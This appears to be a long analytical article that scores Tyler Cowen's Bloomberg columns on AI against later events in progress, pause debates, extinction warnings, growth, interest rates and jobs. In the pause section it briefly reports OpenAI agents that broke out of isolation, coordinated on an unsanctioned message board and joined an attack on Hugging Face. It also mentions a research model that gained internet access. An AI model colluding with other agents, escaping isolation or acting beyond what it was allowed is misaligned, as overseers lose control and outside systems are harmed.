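# Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg Opinion columns on AI, 2023–2025, scored against events

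## The columns, how they are scored, and the claims of early 2023

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution. From July 2016 until the spring of 2025 he also wrote an opinion column for Bloomberg. Roush (2016), in *Cowen joins Bloomberg View as columnist*, reported his arrival at Bloomberg View, as Bloomberg Opinion was then called. On 1 April 2025 Cowen moved to The Free Press, a start-up news site, and also posted his announcement on his blog, under the title *The Free Press*. In it he predicted that AI programs would "pretty soon" write better columns than most of what leading outlets print, but this forecast does not count towards his Bloomberg record.

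From January 2023 Cowen used the Bloomberg column to argue that AI would improve fast, spread slowly, add modestly to economic growth and cause no mass unemployment, and that pausing it would be a mistake. The record for early 2023 rests on these columns:

- *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*, January 2023
- *Who Will Be AI's First Billionaire? Trick Question*, 16 February 2023
- *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, 3 April 2023
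- *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, May 2023
- *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, in print by 3 June 2023

The forum post *practicing my handwriting in 1439* quotes another column, about the falling value of writing skill, without giving its title. Later columns covered growth, education and the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

Many of these columns survive in full only as copies in other newspapers, whose editors change titles and sometimes get dates wrong. The January column also ran as *Don't blink; AI like ChatGPT is improving quickly*. One copy of the May column is dated 14 March 2023, although Cowen says in it that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google "last week", which happened in May. The Star Tribune shortened the column and cut the words "last week".

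A checkable claim is a statement about the future that some observation could count for or against. Each claim gets one of four verdicts: "borne out so far," "contradicted so far," "not yet due," or "cannot be checked." "Not yet due" means that the deadline has not passed. "Cannot be checked" covers claims too vague to measure and counterfactual claims about a policy that nobody tried. Where Cowen gave no date, the verdict covers only whether events have moved in the direction he predicted.

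### Fast progress

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Cowen wrote that "many people are in for a shock". He asked what the next five years would bring, a period that ends in January 2028.

His evidence was mostly his own experience with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from a huge body of writing. OpenAI's GPT-2 had not impressed him in 2019, GPT-3 had intrigued him a year later, and ChatGPT impressed him greatly. ChatGPT had earned a D on an undergraduate labour economics exam set by his colleague Bryan Caplan. A model from Anthropic, not yet on general release, had passed a blind-graded graduate exam in law and economics. Cowen also cited AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became the best chess player in history after about four hours of playing against itself. He did not expect language models to match that, since they deal with messier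 material and need constant corporate investment. But he wrote that they "can make leaps", whereas cars improve a little every year.

Cowen named two early uses for the models. The first was writing software, where they made plenty of mistakes, but correcting a draft often takes less effort than starting from nothing. He thought they were most useful for the boring parts of programming, which would free good programmers to experiment. The second was tutoring, which he expected them to do much better soon. He also said in passing that none of this would lead to mass unemployment.

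On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Claude also wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*), and engineers there increasingly direct and review. Cowen's idea that a human would correct a machine's draft has held up well, but his guess that the machine would get the boring parts underestimated what it could do.

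The prediction is borne out so far, with about a year of the window left. But Cowen wrote in the same column that he had no prediction for the rate of improvement, so he cannot claim to have foreseen this one, and "a shock" to "many people" is an easy standard to meet. He did get the direction right, at a time when, by his own account, some of the people he knew had not heard of these models and others only complained about them. His claim that language models do not develop along smooth, continuous lines cannot be checked, because he named no measure on which a jump would show. The proof and the code don't show whether tutoring has improved, which depends as much on classrooms as on models.

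### Fortunes

The phrase "unimaginable fortunes" comes from Cowen's blog. New Savanna's *AI and the future* (2023), another blogger's post of 19 February, shows that he posted an extract from the column under the title "Why AI will not create unimaginable fortunes". In the column itself, Cowen made the milder claim that AI's "early pioneers won't get especially rich" relative to how much it changes the world. *Who will be AI's first billionaire?* (2023), the copy in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, has the same wording.

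He reasoned that a truly fundamental technology changes every part of the economy, and can do so only by becoming free or easy to get in many sectors. Sellers would make money but would struggle to keep more than a small part of the value. Most of the gain would go to the workers and consumers who use it.

New Savanna agreed that AI would spread through the economy and raised the question of cost. The post quotes an estimate of about $300 million to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and about $30 billion for one ten times larger. Costs that high count both for and against Cowen's argument. They keep competitors out, which lets the few companies that can pay charge more, but they also reduce profits.

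Cowen's January 2023 column mentioned Anthropic only as a name attached to a test version. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. By the end of the first day it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026).

That sum is the price of all the shares together, not one person's fortune. But anyone who held more than about 0.06 per cent of the company that evening was a billionaire on paper, and at least one founder probably held that much. The joke in Bloomberg's headline, that the hunt for AI's first billionaire was a trick question, now looks wrong.

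The column's claim is about the ratio of what the owners keep to what Anthropic's AI is worth to the world, and the share price gives only the numerator. If the owners keep 5%, $1.75 trillion implies a total of $35 trillion, and Cowen is right by a wide margin. If they keep half, the total is $3.5 trillion and he is wrong. Nobody has measured that share, so the Bloomberg claim cannot be checked. Events so far contradict the blog title, at least for companies.

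### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter at the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

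Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter calling for an AI pause. Much of the commentary was still hostile, as Meyer (2023) noted a day later in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Cowen's Bloomberg column, *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023), followed on 6 April. He was hardly alone in opposing the pause, though Mowshowitz, a blogger who was glad of the letter, called him the "de facto opposition leader". Mowshowitz was answering what Cowen had posted on his own blog and on Twitter, but most of Mowshowitz's replies also apply to the Bloomberg column.

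Cowen's column of 3 April opens by arguing that merely announcing a voluntary pause would draw in regulators and Congress, perhaps with investigations, and that politicians would then polarise the issue. Mowshowitz replied that the plan needed no politics, because at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and they had only to agree among themselves. This only partly answers Cowen, because the letter also asked for a moratorium as a fallback and for new regulatory authorities.

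Cowen also asked what proof would allow work to resume, since without an answer the delay could go on indefinitely. Mowshowitz conceded much of this. The signers wanted developers to be confident that a system's effects would be positive, and he thought this standard "not so far from a de facto ban". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked much the same question as Cowen. Mowshowitz answered that he would resume once robust checks showed the models to be nowhere near a dangerous threshold, but he admitted that people still needed time to work out what those checks would be. He did object to Cowen's habit of treating a temporary pause as permanent. Cowen's grounds were that temporary government programmes tend to last, but the laboratories' agreement would not have been a government programme.

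On national security, Cowen asked who could say that Chinese companies would stop too. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a reprint of a piece by one of his Bloomberg colleagues, quotes him on this. Mowshowitz thought six months was too short for anyone to lose a significant lead, because companies could keep gathering data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it, and then train a better successor. He also considered large training runs the easiest stage to control, since they are slow and need a lot of specialised equipment.

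The same list of permitted work makes Cowen's fear that a pause would drain talent from America's most innovative companies less plausible, since most of their researchers would still have had plenty to do. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which argues against pausing, later reported that thousands of AI company employees had asked the U.S. government to support international work on technical and governance tools for AI. People who sign such a petition seem unlikely to resign over a six-month pause, though we don't know how their colleagues would have reacted.

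Cowen's remaining objection was that a delay would accomplish very little. He asked how much more people would have understood about social media if everyone had suspended its development for six months in 2006. Hardly anyone disputed the point. His Bloomberg colleague reached the same view from the history of weapons, noting that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to internationalise nuclear research in 1946 and that the treaty limiting the spread of the bomb came into force only in 1970. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, refused to sign because six months was far too short. Mowshowitz agreed that the pause would do little by itself but valued it as practice, because he reasoned that companies that have never coordinated on something small will not manage it on something large.

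If a six-month pause would have changed little, though, it would also have done little harm. Most of the harms Cowen listed would arise only if the pause lasted longer, so his case depends heavily on the argument about indefinite extension. His critics answered that argument least well.

Cowen had made a different case on his blog the week before, in an essay that the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that Americans had lived in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change, and that nobody could foresee what AI would bring. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reduced this to the claim that since everything is uncertain, everything will be fine. That objection doesn't apply to the Bloomberg column, which names particular harms and how they would come about.

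In May, after Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, Cowen argued that knowing how to build AI does not make anyone an expert on its effects on society. He had seen no systematic weighing of costs and benefits from those who wanted to stop. He thought the debate was largely about prior beliefs and stated his own: decentralised societies are fairly robust, rivalry between nations is permanent, and intellectuals easily talk themselves into doom. He expected safety to come from building AI and fixing problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion". He added that his critics thought future AIs would find it relatively simple to coordinate.

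Some evidence on that last point now favours the critics. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. However, the agents all came from one company, so the incident did not test Cowen's hope that different AI systems would check one another.

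No industry-wide pause happened, so his predictions about one cannot be checked. The closest equivalent is two short stoppages at OpenAI. On 18 August 2026, the company announced a two-week halt to some of its training, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the largest training runs now have no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an order.

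Both pauses ended on time or nearly so, which is only slight evidence against the fear of indefinite extension, because one company stopped for its own reasons and decided for itself when to restart. Cowen worried about outsiders making that decision. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, did subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic in a probe that began that summer, and CBS News (October 2026) tied the probe to safety incidents in its headline, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. AI had also become a political issue despite three years without a pause. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for one, as Londoño (2026) recounts with disapproval in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*.

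### The extinction warning

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it. Cowen, who did not believe in the risk, called the statement a publicity stunt "more likely to generate backlash than assent".

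Some of his reasons concerned the signers. He expected voters to ask why the signers did not stop if they were so worried, and he doubted that the usual reply, that someone less responsible would take over, would persuade anyone. He thought too many of the signers lived on the West Coast, and he wondered where the community bankers and car dealers were. He also objected that the group had no policy to offer, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would say how to deflect it. He added that the group had tied its cause to pandemics, for which the United States was still unprepared after more than a million deaths.

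His most interesting reason was that talk of extinction would push ordinary regulators aside and hand AI to the national security establishment. Because that establishment's first aim is to beat foreign rivals, alarm would speed up AI development. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 partly fits this prediction, since it used the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. But the reports went to the Commerce Department, and the order gave much of the remaining work to civilian agencies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

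California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law is a modest form of assent. Polls offer weak evidence in the same direction. Pew Research Center surveys found about half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025, but the question was about AI in daily life and did not mention extinction.

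In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, gave a personal estimate of that risk above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) judged that the subject "seems to have gone mainstream". Sharp's *Some of All Fears* (2026) accepted that anxiety about AI was rational but called ten days of this conversation "absurd and irresponsible".

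Events so far have contradicted the direction of Cowen's forecast. The idea he expected to repel people now appears in a state law and the general news. His defenders could fairly credit this to the incidents and resignations of 2026 rather than to the 2023 sentence, but no one can separate their effects. Coxon's resignation also met Cowen's objection that people this worried ought to stop.

He closed the column with a lighter prediction that capitalism would commodify existential risk and that slogans about AI safety would soon appear on T-shirts. He set no threshold, so the prediction cannot be checked, though "P(doom)", jargon for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, became a catchphrase.

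### The investment challenge

By 2026 Cowen had started demanding that people who worry about AI risk name investments that follow from their view. Yglesias (2026) describes this challenge in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* and replies that the financial advice he has had from such people is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off. Some of them recommend options that pay only if the stock market rises a great deal.

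According to Yglesias, people worried about AI believe that it will become transformative quickly and that this creates a real chance of human extinction. They base their policy views on the chance of extinction and their investments on the speed. They agree with the enthusiasts about speed, so he argues that those who call AI a bubble are the ones who should bet against it. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view is not more clearly different from optimism, and he predicts that Cowen will not be satisfied.

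Cowen's demand has a flaw that no cleverer choice of investments can fix. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 90 per cent chance that shares triple will buy shares just as an optimist would, because no asset can reward her for being right about the 10 per cent if nobody is left to collect. Her portfolio shows how fast she thinks AI will move, but almost nothing about how dangerous she thinks it is.

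The challenge is not a forecast, so it gets no verdict. But one of the tips Yglesias regrets ignoring, to take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, bears on an earlier forecast.

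## 2023 and 2024: modest growth and uneven adoption

### A quarter to half a point

In an August 2023 column, Cowen estimated that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to the yearly economic growth rate. He called this his "best guess" and stressed the word "guess". Some analysts had suggested that AI could push US growth to 30% a year. Advisor Perspectives, a site for financial advisers, reprinted the column in full.

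Cowen began with Britain's Industrial Revolution, which economic historians usually rank as the greatest improvement in living standards ever. Yet the British economy grew by only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, and even in its best period, from 1831 to 1873, it averaged about 2.4%. The growth was revolutionary because it continued for decades. Cowen argued that it could not go much faster because each step depended on others. A steel factory might need a railway nearby, and the railway needed agreement on the track's width.

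He expected AI to run into the same problem. Once intelligence is plentiful, production is limited by everything else it needs. If AI suggests many more medical treatments, they still have to go through clinical trials, and Cowen thought the number of new ideas might even make the delays worse.

He also pointed out that Korea, China and India have brought an enormous number of potential researchers into the world economy, yet on average the United States grew faster in the 1960s than it has more recently. In his Marginal Revolution post about the column, *The economic impact of AI*, he credited this observation to the economist Garett Jones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the history, because nobody knows how fast America would have grown without those researchers. If good ideas are getting harder to find, their work may have kept growth from falling. Many of them also worked in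 their home countries, where the economy at times grew by 10% a year or more.

Even an extra quarter to half a point of annual growth, Cowen's range, matters a great deal if it lasts. He started from US income of about $80,000 a head. After 50 years of 2% growth, that becomes about $215,000. At 2.25% it becomes about $243,000, which is 13% more, and at 2.5% about $275,000, which is 28% more.

Cowen later dropped the quarter-point lower end of his range. In *Tyler Cowen*, Patel's interview with him from the 2024 Progress Conference, he gave "something like half a percentage point a year". In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a February 2025 post on his own blog, he again gave only half a point and called it "very much a guess". He did not explain why he had dropped the lower figure. The Bloomberg forecast is still the full range.

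### Could growth be ten times faster?

Steel mills and railways may be a poor guide to AI that can replace workers outright and do research. *The Great Inflection?*, a spring 2023 debate between economist Matt Clancy and research scientist Tamay Besiroglu, considers whether such AI would cause explosive growth. Besiroglu defined that as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least ten years, or about 20% a year for the United States. He put the chance at 65% once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

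Besiroglu's case rests on a standard growth model in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas. An economy that doubles its machines and workers can double its output by copying what it already does. But the extra workers also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. In the past, higher output led to more workers and ideas only slowly, because people can only have so many children. Computer chips have no such limit, so a richer economy can buy more of them and use them to run AI that does more research, which makes the economy richer again.

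Clancy answered with a simple model in which invention takes many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half of them, the people who used to do that half can help with the rest, so progress doubles in speed and then stops accelerating. If machines instead take over 1% of the tasks each year, the remaining tasks get 1% more people each year. But if invention also gets 1% harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks the twentieth century looked much like this. In his model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

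Besiroglu expected exactly that. The computing power used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months for a decade, and he argued that bottlenecks would hold growth down only if AI remained unable to do a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more. So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will become able to do the last tasks.

Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this objection to Cowen, who replied that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy. These institutions can ignore AI without going out of business, and he thought it would take perhaps 30 years to replace them. He also appealed to "cost disease", the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of spending. When one industry becomes more productive, it pays higher wages, so barbershops must pay more too or lose their barbers to better jobs. Patel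 objected that this depends on workers being scarce, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen said the point was more general, because adding a lot of one ingredient makes additional units of it less valuable and the other ingredients more valuable. As an example, he said that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence.

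Weak gains in the protected half of the economy cannot fully explain why Cowen's estimate is so low. Even if AI adds nothing there, an overall boost of half a point requires only one extra point in the other half, which is a very small gain for software, media, finance and manufacturing if AI is as good as Cowen believes. His estimate therefore also depends on strong bottlenecks within the competitive sectors. He argued for these in the February 2025 post, writing that the least capable participant often sets the pace and that this participant will soon be the human.

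He also told Patel that he trusts AI experts about AI and experts on the spread of technology about how slowly it spreads. The experts on the spread of technology learned from inventions such as electricity, which could not help people rewire their own factories, so their evidence would not cover an AI that installs itself. But a regulator or a university committee can refuse an AI however capable it is. I find Cowen's answer convincing about the next ten years and much less convincing about the next fifty.

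Published estimates mostly fall within Cowen's range or above it. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the OECD expects AI to add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if they adopt it quickly. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is more optimistic than Cowen. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes him as expecting productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine.

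The economist Charles Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of what goes into production, would raise GDP by 19% (also reported by Conversable Economist). Spread over 30 years, that is about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. But Jones assumed the bottlenecks in his calculation, so it estimates their effect if they exist and isn't evidence that they do.

### Data centres and productivity

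The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI visibly contributed to this growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported from the first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment had risen at an annual rate of 37.4%.

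Cowen's forecast, however, depends on people getting more done with AI, not on the construction of data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the construction has contributed. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to US GDP. He estimated that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the boom in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

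These are total gains since the boom began in mid-2024. Over a little more than two years, 0.6% is roughly a quarter of a point a year, the bottom of Cowen's range. He shouldn't get credit for it, because he was predicting a lasting improvement, and in Furman's model most of the gain reverses if the spending stops and the shares fall.

Productivity is the better measure for that. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the gain over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Furman told Feng that productivity growth had also averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and he thought AI might have contributed about half a point in total over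 that period. Four Federal Reserve economists also judged the effect small so far and attributed the recent improvement mostly to causes older than generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

The clearest hint of a larger effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, against 2.17% in the whole economy, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But from 2010 to 2026 growth averaged 7.68% in the sector and 1.22% in the whole economy, so both have sped up while the ratio between them has stayed a little over six to one. The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers.

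National statistics will not confirm or refute Cowen's estimate for a long time. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, each year is independent, and the growth rate without AI is known, then average growth over *n* years has a standard error of 2/√*n* points. Half a point equals two standard errors when *n* = (2 × 2/0.5)² = 64 years. A quarter of a point would take 256 years, and the full point that Furman expects would take 16. In practice nobody knows what growth would have been without AI, which makes the effect even harder to detect, though studies of particular firms and industries could give an answer sooner.

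Growth of 20% or 30% would show up almost at once, and it has not happened. Cowen predicted that the effect would be "noticeable but not shocking", and at least the "not shocking" part has held so far. His range of a quarter to half a percentage point cannot be checked yet. The slow growth has not refuted Besiroglu, because his forecast applies only once AI does nearly all the work.

### Interest rates

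Cowen's next economic forecast began more boldly. In Bloomberg Opinion's *AI Could Have A Surprising Effect On Interest Rates*, he made a "bold prediction" that real interest rates would rise "for a considerable period of time". By the end of the column he was calling it "more a guess than a prediction", though he still thought the change could last for several decades. The column was in print by 27 March 2024, the date on one of several reprints, Deccan Herald's shorter *AI could have a surprising effect on interest rates* (2024).

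The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. It had been falling for about 40 years, and many economists expected it to stay low as societies grew richer and saved more. Cowen thought AI would reverse this by creating huge demand for investment in chips, power stations and much else, while ageing populations spent their savings. If AI also made capital more productive, borrowers could afford to pay higher rates. He suggested that artificial general intelligence could raise investment by 5% of GDP or more in a fairly short time.

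Part of this has happened. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5% of GDP, by Furman's count. He explains that this spending pushes interest rates up because it adds demand to an economy already at full employment, so the Federal Reserve has to restrain borrowing elsewhere. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to crowding out by data centres.

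The usual measure of real rates is the yield on Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. According to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who had made a related argument about AI and interest rates, the ten-year real rate was below minus 1% in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. It was a little under 2% when Cowen's column appeared. So most of the rise from negative rates came before his forecast and the data-centre boom, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation.

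Inflation is again a rival to AI investment as an explanation for higher interest rates. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026 and that the Federal Reserve may raise rates further. When prices rise this fast, nominal interest rates have to go up just to keep the real rate where it was. Heavy government borrowing also pushes rates up, so a bond yield alone doesn't show how much is due to AI investment.

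Cowen's growth forecast also implies that AI's effect on interest rates could be small. In an example from Chow and colleagues, real rates rise from 3% to 31% when growth reaches 30%, or about one point for each point of growth. At that ratio, an extra half point of growth would raise real rates by only about half a point, although the rush to invest could raise them more for a while. Later in 2024, Cowen told Patel that real rates looked "startlingly normal", which he took as a sign that markets did not expect very rapid growth. The interest-rate forecast has decades left to run, so it is too early to score.

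### Who adopts AI first

In *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*, which Advisor Perspectives carried on 25 October 2024, Cowen argued that AI's effect on an organisation would depend on how easily it can go out of business. A programming firm or media company that falls behind loses its customers, while a state university, government office or charity can do a poor job for decades and survive. He therefore predicted heavy pressure to adopt AI in competitive sectors and little in protected ones, where individuals might use it mainly to lighten their own work.

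Cowen thought uneven adoption would further limit growth. If AI makes some products very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and the sectors slow to adopt AI become a larger part of GDP. Further gains in the sectors that use AI then add less to overall growth.

Adoption has been uneven. Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly among firms but that most used it lightly or not at all. Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI. Others, he said, have become less productive for now because they are paying people to experiment with it, and most have not yet used it on any scale.

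So far, that supports Cowen's forecast of unevenness, but not necessarily his explanation. Most American firms face competition, yet most of them still barely use AI. Manufacturers compete globally, but their productivity rose at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America. The information sector has done far better, but its workers deal with text, code and data, which AI handles well. The kind of work may matter more than the threat of bankruptcy. A fair test would compare similar office jobs in competitive firms and protected institutions.

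Cowen's most precise deadline was for programming consultancies. He wrote that if they did not keep pace, "in a year or two they will be gone". The two years ended in October 2026, but the forecast cannot be checked because he did not say what keeping pace involved, which leaves us to judge whether a firm kept pace only by whether it survived. However, the generally slow adoption of AI suggests that firms have more time than he thought.

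His predictions about prices have had mixed results. He expected sectors that use AI to cut their costs rapidly and their products to become very cheap. Software should have been among the first, since he noted that language models were already doing a huge amount of programming. But Carollo and colleagues found that software prices had risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. A better product can be good value at a higher price, though so far software prices have moved in the opposite direction from his prediction.

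He also wrote that good graphic design would become "super-cheap or maybe even free". Anyone can now get a passable picture from an AI system for almost nothing, but this prediction can't be checked either. The result depends on what he meant by "quality", which he didn't define, and on whether a client is paying for the picture or for someone who knows which picture to use.

Cowen thought Harvard's tuition might not budge and might even go up. Harvard raised it by nearly 5% for 2025–26, to a little over $59,000. The forecast has held so far, but only a price cut could have contradicted it, and universities were raising their fees long before AI could have affected them.

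## 2023 and 2024: jobs and education

### Mass unemployment

Cowen said in January 2023 that AI would not cause mass unemployment, but he gave no date or figure. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20%, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by Stanford economists.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which makes the labour market look slightly stronger than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell because people left the labour force (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year, but even if all those people still wanted work and counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

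*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, because AI is a more flattering explanation than overhiring during the pandemic. Goldman's model-based estimate of the net loss in affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Over a year, that is less than 0.1% of US employment.

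If AI were driving unemployment, the rate should have risen fastest in the jobs that AI can do. SIEPR found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

Cowen's claim is therefore borne out so far, but a recession would be a much harder test. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, and he thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers. Many displaced workers find other jobs, so this is not a forecast of 9% unemployment, but a downturn would concentrate the losses in a short period. Cowen still held his view in February 2026, when he said "absolutely not" to mass unemployment on the podcast EconTalk (2026). He expected new jobs in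 energy and in testing the drugs that AI would help to invent.

### Young workers

A low national rate can hide serious trouble for a small group, such as people looking for their first proper job. The most detailed evidence on them is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compares employment by age.

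From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

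The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people for these jobs, not from more of them leaving or being fired. Base pay has hardly moved. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, as judged from records of how they use Anthropic's Claude. It is flat or rising where they mostly use AI as an aid.

A decline this large can barely show in the national figures. The two most exposed groups employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25, so an 11% fall in those groups removes about 6% of the age group's jobs. Workers of that age are less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss is at most 0.6% of all employment, and growth in less exposed jobs offset most of it.

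Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9. The reason is unclear. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

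The gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. This sixfold difference is a bigger problem than the argument over causes because it leaves the size of the national decline in doubt.

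Other economists blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment benefit records to show that the risk of claiming rose in exposed occupations from early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once they accounted for interest rates, the period after the release explained almost none of the remaining change in risk. Benefit claims miss many graduates who have never had a job, so they also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that before ChatGPT's release, graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

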